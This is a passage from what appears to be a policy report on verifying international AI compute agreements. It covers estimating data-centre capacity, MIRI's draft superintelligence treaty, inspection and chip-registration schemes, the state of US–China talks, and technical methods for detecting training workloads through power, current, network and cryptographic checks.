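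If a company discloses its chip type, an analyst no longer has to guess how much compute each megawatt supports. If it also discloses the number of chips, the analyst can calculate compute directly and check the result against the cooling equipment. The table applies this to the 100 MW site, using Horinger's compute per megawatt for the slower chips.

| What the analyst has | Estimate of compute (H100e) |
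|---|---|
| An estimate of power, with either Huawei's or Nvidia's chips possible | 34,000 to 169,000 |
| The same estimate, and the disclosed chip type | 86,000 to 169,000 |
| The disclosed type and number of chips | 121,000, if the disclosure is true |

The formulas also help to interpret vague disclosures, such as Crusoe's figure of 50,000 GB200s per building at Abilene. If these were individual GPUs, they would need 104 MW of IT power at 2,088 watts each, and the building would need 146 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4. This nearly matches Epoch AI's figure of 147 MW. Epoch AI has also found that people in the industry usually mean individual GPUs when they quote a number of GB200 chips.

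Company disclosures can overstate a site's power. On 17 January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". According to Tom's Hardware, Epoch AI replied two days later that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling. That was too little to run 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. Epoch AI later estimated the site's IT power at 490 MW in April and 946 MW in mid-June. With overheads, the June figure is more than a gigawatt, so the site reached that level about five months after Musk's announcement.

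SpaceX's filing is better evidence than Musk's post because securities law penalises companies that mislead investors in such documents. It describes clusters that together contain at least 440,000 chips, and Epoch AI calculated its figure of 1,112,000 H100e directly from that number. But Epoch AI had to interpret the filing's term "compute power". It assumed this meant the power of the servers alone, so it added 14 per cent for shared equipment. As a check, it calculated that the site's cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and its electricity supply about 900 MW, both within about 10 per cent of the 946 MW it had derived from the filing.

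Outside checks are good at exposing exaggeration on the scale of Musk's but would be less good at exposing a company that understated its chips. If the owner of the 100 MW site reported 48,000 chips but had 67,000, the difference would be no larger than the ordinary error in a power estimate. The 19,000 unreported chips would be enough for a large cluster.

### Capacity and use

Every figure so far describes a site's capacity at full use. Spinning fans show that a building is running, but not how heavily the operator is using its chips. The technology company Tencent estimated that chips in Chinese computing centres were in use less than 30 per cent of the time on average, according to Chinese press reports cited by ABC Color. But the head of Xuanwu Zhisuan, which rents out computing at Horinger, said the company installs only enough for its contracts plus a 10 per cent reserve.

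Estimates of the share of installed chips in use are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that China would need at least about 558,000 H100e for its known AI work. It then assumed that 20 per cent of installed chips were running at any moment, which gave a total of 2.8 million installed. It considered rates from 10 to 30 per cent plausible, which would give totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

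A site's electricity meter would give a monitor a better idea of how active the site was, but the monitor could not convert the reading directly into FLOP, because chips use some electricity while idle and busy chips do different amounts of useful work depending on the job.

The difference between a site's capacity and its actual use can determine whether it exceeds a limit on training. At peak speed, Horinger's 81,000 H100e could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, two and a half times the computation used to train Grok 4. If the chips were busy only 30 per cent of the time, the total would be less than Grok 4 needed. A monitor with only outside estimates would have to plan for the higher figure, because Huawei could use the idle chips without adding anything that a satellite could see.

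## How an agreement would use declared sites and inspections

Inspectors inside a data centre could replace many outside estimates with direct measurements. At Horinger, for example, they could count Huawei's chips and attach meters to show how busy they are. They would need an agreement that let them in, which researchers have so far only proposed. In outline, governments would declare their sites under these proposals and check each other's declarations against what they already knew. Inspectors would count the chips and keep watch on them. Governments would then report any changes, and inspectors could visit undeclared sites.

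### The proposals

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, an early survey by Wasil and colleagues, lists ten ways to detect an unauthorised data centre or training run and groups them by whose cooperation each one needs.

| Method | Whose cooperation it needs | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Nobody's | Build underground, or pump the heat into water |
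| Whistleblowers | Nobody's | Keep the project small and secret |
| Energy monitoring | Nobody's | Put the data centre inside a power plant |
| Customs data | Nobody's | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
| Financial intelligence | Nobody's | Buy through shell companies |
| Data-centre inspections | The suspected state's | Hide hardware, or falsify logs |
| Chip-factory inspections | The suspected state's | Hide production lines |
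| AI-developer inspections | The suspected state's | Hide code, or use an organisation not registered as an AI developer |
| Chip location tracking | Chip makers' | Alter the chip, or fake its location |
| Chip-based reporting | Chip makers' | Alter the chip's built-in software, or split up the training run |

Company announcements are not among the ten methods, but they make several of them more useful. For example, customs officials who know how many chips the announced sites in a region need can spot imports far above that number. Wasil and colleagues expect the strengths of one method to cover the weaknesses of another. That works less well when a single plan evades several methods at once. A state that made its own chips and installed them underground with a small, loyal staff would make customs data, satellite images and whistleblowers less useful.

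Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examined which verification methods could start soonest against a state willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. They concluded that inspectors could begin visiting data centres immediately if governments let them in, but chips that securely report their location were at least two years away.

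The most detailed proposal is the treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI researchers published in November 2025. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks, until they can do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body would keep the records and coordinate inspections.

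The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires advance approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training Grok 4 took 500 times the upper limit, so companies could not train new frontier models. They could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

These limits explain why the draft requires governments to declare any cluster above 16 H100e, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A cluster just below the threshold would therefore be too slow to be much use for a banned run.

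MIRI calls its numbers best guesses, and a less ambitious treaty could set higher ones. If it banned only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the same two-year test would exempt clusters of up to 1,600 H100e from registration. That is about nine of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks, whereas MIRI's threshold is less than a tenth of one rack.

### Declaring sites and chips

Under MIRI's draft, each government would have 120 days to put every cluster above the threshold into a declared facility and send the technical body a register. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the network links between them.

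START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, is a close precedent. The two governments agreed, in a classified side agreement, to give each other the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons without making them public. MIRI's register would also be shared with rival governments, because the technical body would have to pass everything it received to the American and Chinese governments.

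Companies would still own their chips. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100e could usually stay where it was, with monitoring equipment added. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100e would move into larger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely. Four months is very little time for this, and MIRI accepts that governments might first have to build more space. As an alternative, it suggests that governments deal with sites above 100,000 H100e in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. Inspectors could then begin with the easiest sites, but anyone cheating would have longer to hide the small ones.

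Public disclosure would help most with the largest sites, many of which are already public knowledge. An official could make a good first list from company announcements, permits and Epoch AI's database. But companies rarely publish chip counts, let alone serial numbers, and even the EU's compulsory register does not include AI chip counts. A government would therefore need to require companies by law to report their clusters, as the Biden administration planned to do. MIRI suggests checking those reports against the sales records of chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server companies such as Dell.

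The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting by AI developers does not remove the need for outside verification. Governments' reports also need outside verification, since governments have more power than any company to hide a site.

### Comparing the declarations with other evidence

Other governments would check the register against satellite images, their own intelligence and the public record. Cold War treaties protected this kind of monitoring. In the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, such as satellites, and START I contained a similar promise. MIRI's draft agreement repeats the promise and also bans deliberate concealment from these methods.

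Parties could argue over the word "deliberate". Amazon's standard buildings have no visible fans, but nobody has suggested that Amazon designed them that way to thwart satellite monitoring. If the UAE put halls underground to protect them from Iranian drones, satellite images would show less, whatever its motive. An agreement could avoid the argument by requiring more inspections at any declared site that is hard to see from above.

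Public information is especially useful here because a government can cite it without exposing a spy or a secret satellite. Suppose China declared 48,000 H100e at Envision's site in Ulanqab, the number Epoch AI counted there in November 2026. American officials could ask why Envision had announced a facility designed for about ten times as much. Under the draft, China would have to acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an answer. China would probably have an innocent answer, because Envision has built only part of the campus.

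A match between the register and a press release would be limited evidence that a number is correct, because the same company could have given a false number to both its government and the public. Satellite images provide a more independent check, but with wide margins of error that an inspection would be meant to reduce.

### Counting the chips and keeping them in place

Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors check a random sample of the declared chips instead of all of them. Suppose a government declares 100,000 chips at a site but has secretly moved 1,000. Each chip the inspectors pick has a 99 per cent chance of being there, so the chance that all 300 chips in a random sample are there is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The inspectors would therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of noticing the removal after checking 0.3 per cent of the chips. If 100 chips were missing, they would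 need to check about 3,000 to have the same chance.

Inspectors who only sampled chips from the register would miss any that were never on it, so they would also need to choose racks at random inside the building and check that the register listed every chip in them.

After the count, inspectors would need to make sure the chips stayed in place. Scher and Thiergart suggest security cameras and controls around the site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. Each seal has a unique identifier and shows whether anyone has tampered with it. Seals work well on nuclear material that sits in a container for years, but data-centre technicians have to open racks to replace failed parts. Inspectors would therefore have to rely more on cameras and on searches at the exits.

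The INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of nuclear missiles, provides a precedent for searches. Inspectors watched the gates of certain former missile factories and could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. A thief could carry an AI chip out in a backpack, so guards at a data centre would have to search people as well as lorries.

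Occasional visits might not be enough. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. MIRI's draft requires continuous monitoring, at first with inspectors on site. MIRI cites the American nuclear regulator as a precedent, since it stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. The same staffing at the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database would take 198 inspectors, and the database probably covers less than half of the world's AI compute.

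Company disclosures could help inspectors plan a visit and decide what to question. Building permits show the layout of the halls, and SpaceX has told investors that Colossus 2 has at least 440,000 chips. If the American register listed only 300,000 there, inspectors would know that one of the two documents was wrong or out of date, but they would still have to count the chips to find out which. Even a correct count wouldn't show what the chips were computing, which requires other checks.

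### Reporting changes

A register of AI chips would go out of date much faster than a list of missile silos. The record for compute at a single site has doubled about every seven months, and a site growing at that rate would add a third to its compute in 90 days. MIRI's draft requires a new register at least every 90 days and 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, within a country or abroad. The technical body would have to approve the move, and inspectors could watch it.

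Broken chips would stay on the register until the technical body had certified their destruction, so that nobody could report working chips as scrap and install them elsewhere. This would mean a lot of paperwork at a large site. If 5 per cent of a site's 100,000 chips failed each year, inspectors would have to account for about 14 a day.

Public records give early warning of new buildings, because permits are issued and land is cleared long before the chips arrive. They are much less useful for detecting that an operator has replaced old chips with faster ones in the same hall.

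Scher and Thiergart describe a method that might in future detect when a chip has been moved. The chip would answer signals from several servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so if an answer arrives within a thousandth of a second of the server sending its signal, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of that server. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret digital key. A state that extracted the key could use the chip elsewhere while another machine answered from the declared site. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to prevent this.

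### Inspecting suspect places

A state may have undeclared sites, however well inspectors watch the declared ones. After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly in buildings close to ones they had been visiting. In 1997 the agency approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives its inspectors wider access to look for undeclared nuclear material in countries that accept it.

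The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting any member request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any place in another member's territory where it suspects a violation. The convention's executive council can block the visit only if three quarters of all its members vote to do so. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the procedure's value as a deterrent is hard to judge.

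MIRI's draft borrows the idea of challenge inspections but makes them much easier to block, because the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each veto a visit to its own territory. This is a serious weakness, since MIRI expects these two governments to be most suspicious of each other. Other governments could at least learn something from a veto. When the IAEA demanded access to two suspected sites in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, revealing a good deal about its intentions.

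If the council approved a visit, the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Until then, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A state could hardly remove 10,000 chips unnoticed in that time, because they would fill about 140 racks, though removing 20 would be much easier. The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, so inspectors would have to choose which unexplained buildings to follow up.

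The requesting government would need credible information, and public records could supply some of it. For example, a large substation beside a supposed warehouse would be a reason to ask questions, and a planning application might contain the answers. If a government kept a site out of all public records, other states would depend on intelligence and whistleblowers. The draft would cancel any part of a nondisclosure agreement that stopped someone from reporting a violation, and offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. MIRI also considered paying whistleblowers, but noted that governments might see this as paying people to betray their country.

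### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

Under START I, a missile above the agreed limit was a violation in itself, whereas an AI chip can be used to train a banned model or to answer a student's questions. Chemical inspections are a better comparison, because the chemical industry uses many dangerous substances for ordinary purposes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, sorts chemicals into three lists by danger and varies its inspections accordingly. MIRI's draft would similarly allow lighter checks on some clusters. Military and intelligence data centres, for instance, might get more automatic monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. That would make the treaty easier to accept, but a government that planned to cheat would probably do so at one of these sites.

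Inspectors at a data centre could also do more commercial damage than inspectors at a missile base, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model itself. Under the draft, inspectors could not remove data from a site, but they would see all the code and training data for any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. An essay in Lawfare suggests using cryptography to reduce the risk. A government would run an agreed program on its secret data and show its rival a result that the rival could verify without seeing the data. Such methods could protect the code, but they would not help find hidden data centres.

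AI technology also changes faster than weapons do. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. If that continued, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take less than 10²² FLOP a little over four years from now, so developers could train it without anyone's approval. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has never fallen nearly that fast. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training and lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds for 30 days without the council's approval. The research ban may be harder to enforce than the limits on chips, because a few people with ordinary computers can work on algorithms.

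Finding inspectors could also be hard. A competent technician can count chips, but inspectors who judge whether training code contains a forbidden method need skills that AI companies want. MIRI estimates that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers in total. They can pay far more than an international agency normally does, and inspectors who hope to work for one of these companies later may be reluctant to offend it. Governments could lend the agency their own experts, but this would make it harder for the agency to look impartial. They could also pay inspectors special rates, but the agency would then find it harder to treat its staff equally.

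### Could such a scheme work now?

MIRI argued in 2025 that its scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. It thinks intelligence services can probably find data centres with computing power equivalent to as few as 10,000 H100 chips, and that inspectors could verify how declared chips were used by monitoring them continuously on site. Scher and Thiergart add that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the start.

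Other researchers are slightly more cautious about timing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin School, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart also think verification is probably feasible even at short notice, but warn that most of the methods they describe need years of development. These judgements are compatible, because inspectors could count and guard chips with existing technology while engineers developed better ways to check what the chips were doing.

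The main technical objection is that developers may learn to split a large training run among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of clusters of about 5,000 chips. If such clusters could work together efficiently, inspectors would have to watch far more places. Inspectors would also have to find chips that a state had bought or smuggled before the agreement began. More capable models are another problem because they could help with AI research without further training. MIRI judged in August 2025 that existing models were not clearly good enough to make this a serious danger, but it warned that monitoring would become harder as they improved. Models have improved a great deal since then, so MIRI's claim that the scheme would work is now weaker.

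The political objections are stronger. MIRI admits that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to accept its terms, and that the United States would give up its lead in AI under the agreement. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, so China could stop an American company from training even a fairly small model. Other countries would have to open their data centres without getting a veto. Governments would also track individual researchers, a power an authoritarian state could abuse.

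The draft would also allow members, as a last resort, to attack data centres that threatened to produce superintelligence. MIRI considers it an advantage that chips concentrated in declared facilities would be easier to disable. A government might see this as a reason not to sign, because it would be telling its rivals the locations of data centres that the treaty might later allow them to attack. India and Pakistan, by contrast, promised not to attack the nuclear sites on the lists they exchanged.

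Governments could work on verification before agreeing to any limits. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judged verification research suitable for cooperation between rivals. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November 2026, the Chinese and Western researchers Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn broad goals into specific claims that each side could check. They divide verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they regard as complementary. They are more tentative than MIRI, and say that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take further research, testing and discussion with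 officials and industry.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The first official US–China talks on AI risks, held in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Even so, in November 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

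Talks resumed in 2026. After a May summit in Beijing, China announced a new AI dialogue, but the United States at first issued no matching statement, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. At a September summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. They also agreed to talk about "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House said the Super Intelligence Dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

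US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US and Chinese governments also expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither government appears to have published any results from the dialogue.

The incident channel would need some of the same groundwork as a register of chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the US–China relationship could support.

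Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They also promised more cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rules. The timing is unlikely to have reassured Chinese officials who already suspected that American proposals on compute were meant to hold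 China back.

None of the announced arrangements includes a limit on compute, a declaration of data centres or a right to inspect them. MIRI sketches a gradual path in which the two governments would first set up secure communication channels and confidentially exchange the locations and capacities of data centres used for the most consequential AI systems, and negotiate limits only later. The incident channel would be a small part of that early stage, but the governments have not announced any exchange of locations. Trump has said that Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to the Russian newspaper AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), which would give them another chance to discuss such an exchange.

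## Finding out what a known data centre is computing

A data centre's cabinets and cables look the same whether it is training a banned model, answering customers' questions or standing idle, so inspectors could count every chip without learning what the site is computing. To find out, they would need measurements from the hardware or help from the site's operators.

### Rules that depend on the workload

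Checking compliance with some rules doesn't require knowing what a data centre is computing. If an agreement required a site to shut down, for example, a power meter could show whether the operator had complied.

| Rule | What a verifier has to know | Are location and capacity enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down a site | Whether the chips have power | Yes, with a power reading |
| Limit the number of chips in a country | How many chips there are | Yes, if the count is complete |
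| Limit the size of training runs | Which jobs are training, and how much computation each has used | Only for sites too small to break the limit |
| Test models before release | Which model is running, and whether it passed | No |
| Ban certain training methods or data | The training code and data | No |

Limits on training are harder to check than limits on chips, because a verifier has to distinguish training from other computing and add up the compute used in each whole run. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that rules on frontier AI increasingly single out models by their training compute, yet regulators rely on developers' own reports because they have no technical means of verifying it.

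Rules on training methods require the most access to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that developers who train on monitored clusters submit all their code to inspectors, who would look for forbidden methods. Inspectors might also review the training data, but improvements to data could be difficult to detect, and negotiators could struggle even to define them. A limit on the amount of AI-generated data might be easier to write.

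### Company records and power meters

For billing and fraud detection, cloud companies already record how many chip-hours each customer uses, on which chips, and how much power and network capacity the work takes. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), programs trained on similar data identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Billing records would also name the customers, or at least whoever paid. The records would be useful to a regulator who can punish the company if they are false. A rival government would trust them much less, because the company controls the software that produces them.

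A verifier's own power meter avoids that problem. During training, the chips calculate together, then exchange results and wait for the slowest chip, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Power use during inference is less regular because users' requests arrive at random. The two also differ over longer periods. Training keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of how these sites affect the electricity supply.

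Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a site's main supply could detect the rhythm of AI training. The meter would have to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. The rhythm drifts when chips overheat or network links slow down, so a program that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses it. The researchers therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. It measures the strength of each frequency in successive short stretches of the recording, then finds the strongest sequence of frequencies that changes only gradually from one stretch to the next.

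This method used five-minute recordings and detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that operators did not try to hide. It raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of recordings without a large training run. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the results from a whole day, and this version raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of permitted work.

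All these results come from simulated power readings, because companies do not share real measurements of whole sites. One job also took 90 per cent of the simulated site's peak power, which made the rhythm in the power readings easier to find than at a site with many equal tenants. An operator could lower the detection rate by trying to hide a training run, but the most effective method the researchers tested nearly doubled the computation needed to train a small model.

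Detecting this rhythm, even perfectly, would not prove that a data centre is training a model, because processing a large batch of documents with a finished model can produce a similar cycle. If an agreement allowed small training runs, the verifier would also need to know the size of the detected run, which the rhythm does not show.

### Sensors on individual servers

A sensor closer to the chip can pick up much more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, at ten million readings a second, while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A program trained on recordings of some of the models then distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not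 in its training data.

Training stood out mainly because each step includes an optimiser update, which changes the model's weights and doesn't happen during inference. During the update, the chip probably spends much of its time waiting for memory, so its power use drops briefly in a distinctive pattern.

The H200 can also report its own power use, but Gargiulo and Kulp preferred an outside probe because the operator controls the reporting software and could falsify the readings. However, someone has to install and guard the probes, which would probably require inspectors permanently on site.

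Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a different approach on the same type of chip. He recorded the chip's current during permitted work (inference and idling) and had a program flag any current that looked different. The program needed no examples of training, so the verifier didn't have to guess what a violation would look like. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training. When Kimpson mixed 188 short episodes of training into ordinary inference, the program detected all of them, typically within three seconds.

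In Kimpson's test, the method raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At the same rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. A verifier would have to combine readings from many chips or investigate only persistent alarms. The method also depends on the original recordings of permitted work, and Kimpson found that corrupt recordings could make it miss training without any warning. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely. He used a model of only 168 million parameters, and it is not yet known how well the method works when thousands of chips share one job.

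### The network

Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a group of chips answering questions in text needs to send little data outside the group. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to prevent large training runs, not just detect them. For example, technicians might leave fast links within each group of 128 chips but allow only slow links between groups.

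If the slow links carried 10 megabytes a second, a full set of updates for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 28 hours to send, while text answers would fit easily. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code. But the restriction would also hamper services that send a lot of video, and it would become less effective if developers learned to train models with less communication.

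Network taps, which copy the data passing along a cable, would not affect the speed. Baker and colleagues describe placing taps between the chips to help verifiers compare the intercepted data with the declared job. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting them at the edge of the site instead, in a gateway through which all data would enter and leave.

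The gateway would calculate a hash of each piece of data. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Later the verifier would choose some hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the corresponding data in a secure facility. If the operator had altered the data, it would no longer match the hash the verifier had received.

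A small random sample can be enough to detect false records, as it is when inspectors count chips. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, however much data has passed through the gateway. If only 0.01 per cent are false, the chance falls to 27 per cent.

Cankaya and colleagues have published a design, not a working device. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. The gateway is meant to make it very hard for an operator to get the results of an undeclared job out unnoticed, though it would not stop the job from running. Guards would therefore also have to make sure that the site had no other connection to the outside world.

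### Security features in the chips

Some recent AI chips, including Nvidia's, have a protected mode that can restrict the chip to approved code and prove to an outsider what the chip is running. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is building software that would use such features to give a verifier only a yes-or-no answer on whether a chip is running a particular model or doing training, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026).

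Baker and colleagues think features like these could eventually give the smallest margin of error of any method. For now, each government would have to trust chips that its rival, or its rival's suppliers, might have altered. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper that MIRI published in June 2026, Cankaya advises researchers to give up on chips that both sides trust. AI chips have billions of transistors, and he notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

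A separate security processor beside each AI chip would be simpler to examine. It could check the chip's memory against the declared job, and an enclosure around them could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

### Re-running a sample of the declared work

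Sensors can show that a chip is probably training, but not which model it is training or on what data. For that, the operator has to declare the job and let a verifier repeat parts of it. *ReplayAudit* (2026) sets out a procedure for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model:

1. Before the work starts, the operator commits to the starting model, the settings and the training method.
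2. During the work, it saves copies of the model at regular intervals and records hashes of what it has done.
3. When the work ends, it seals the record so that it cannot change anything unnoticed.
4. Only then does the verifier choose steps at random.
5. The verifier loads the last saved copy before each chosen step, repeats the work from there and compares the results.

If the operator saved a copy every 100 steps, the verifier could check step 7,350 by starting from the copy made at step 7,300 and repeating 50 steps. The verifier must choose which steps to check after the operator has done them, because an operator who knew the choice in advance could do only those steps honestly. The working version of *ReplayAudit* generated its random choices locally, not from a public source that both sides could check, and it could not prove that the training examples came from the declared dataset.

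Repeating a computation may not give exactly the same result, even if the operator reported it honestly, because chips round numbers as they calculate and a different machine may add the same numbers in a different order. *OVIG* (2026) explains that exact repetition is difficult on systems tuned for speed, so it accepts small differences of the kind that hardware produces in an honest run. The tolerance has to be wide enough to avoid false accusations, but the wider it is, the less a match proves. Rules on which data developers may use need a further check. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes one that combines sealed records with random tests to show that a developer did not use particular data, whereas earlier methods could usually show only that it did.

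Zero-knowledge proofs are a kind of cryptography that lets a rival check a result without seeing the data behind it, and they might make it unnecessary to repeat the computation. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a given reply while keeping the weights secret. It worked with Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Checking a proof took 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, but producing one took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

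Proving every reply would take a prohibitive amount of GPU time, but the operator could prove a sample instead. If it first committed to all its replies and then proved one in every 7,200, chosen at random, it would use about 1 per cent more GPU time. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), Anthropic says such proofs could help to verify "compliance with AI pacing requirements".

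FlashProve is not yet ready for that use. According to Ticong in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, it requires a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, and none of 192 replies from an ordinary version matched that version's output from start to finish. Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services. FlashProve also covers only inference, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that recent studies describe zero-knowledge proofs as promising but impractical for training frontier models.

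### Accounting for the chips' time

A repeated job may match its declaration perfectly while other chips at the site do something else. The verifier therefore has to compare all the declared work with what the site could have done:

- Available computation = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation
- Unexplained computation = available computation − declared computation

Utilisation is the chips' actual speed as a share of their peak speed. It is always below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data, for each other or for customers.

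A site with 10,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, could perform 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days (2.59 million seconds). If measured utilisation is 40 per cent, the chips performed about 2.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the operator has declared jobs totalling 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and re-runs of a sample support that figure, 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP remain unexplained.

Whether this gap is a problem depends on the agreement. The gap is two and a half times the largest training run that MIRI's draft treaty would allow. But if the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the site would have to leave a gap of the same size every month for more than three years to exceed it.

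The result depends heavily on utilisation. At 35 per cent, the declared jobs would account for all the available computation, while at 45 per cent the unexplained computation would double to 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Energy readings are too imprecise to settle the matter, and Baker and colleagues list a better method as an open problem. Researchers would have to predict how efficiently a given job should run on a given cluster and how much power it should use, so that a verifier could notice a job that seemed to take more chips or time than predicted.

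Scher and Thiergart describe the same comparison in chip-hours. The operator would keep a register of what its chips did and then show that too few unverified hours remained for a violation. The verifier wouldn't have to identify every job, which helps at a site with hundreds of small customers, but the parties would have to agree on how much unexplained work to tolerate.

### Protecting models and customers' data

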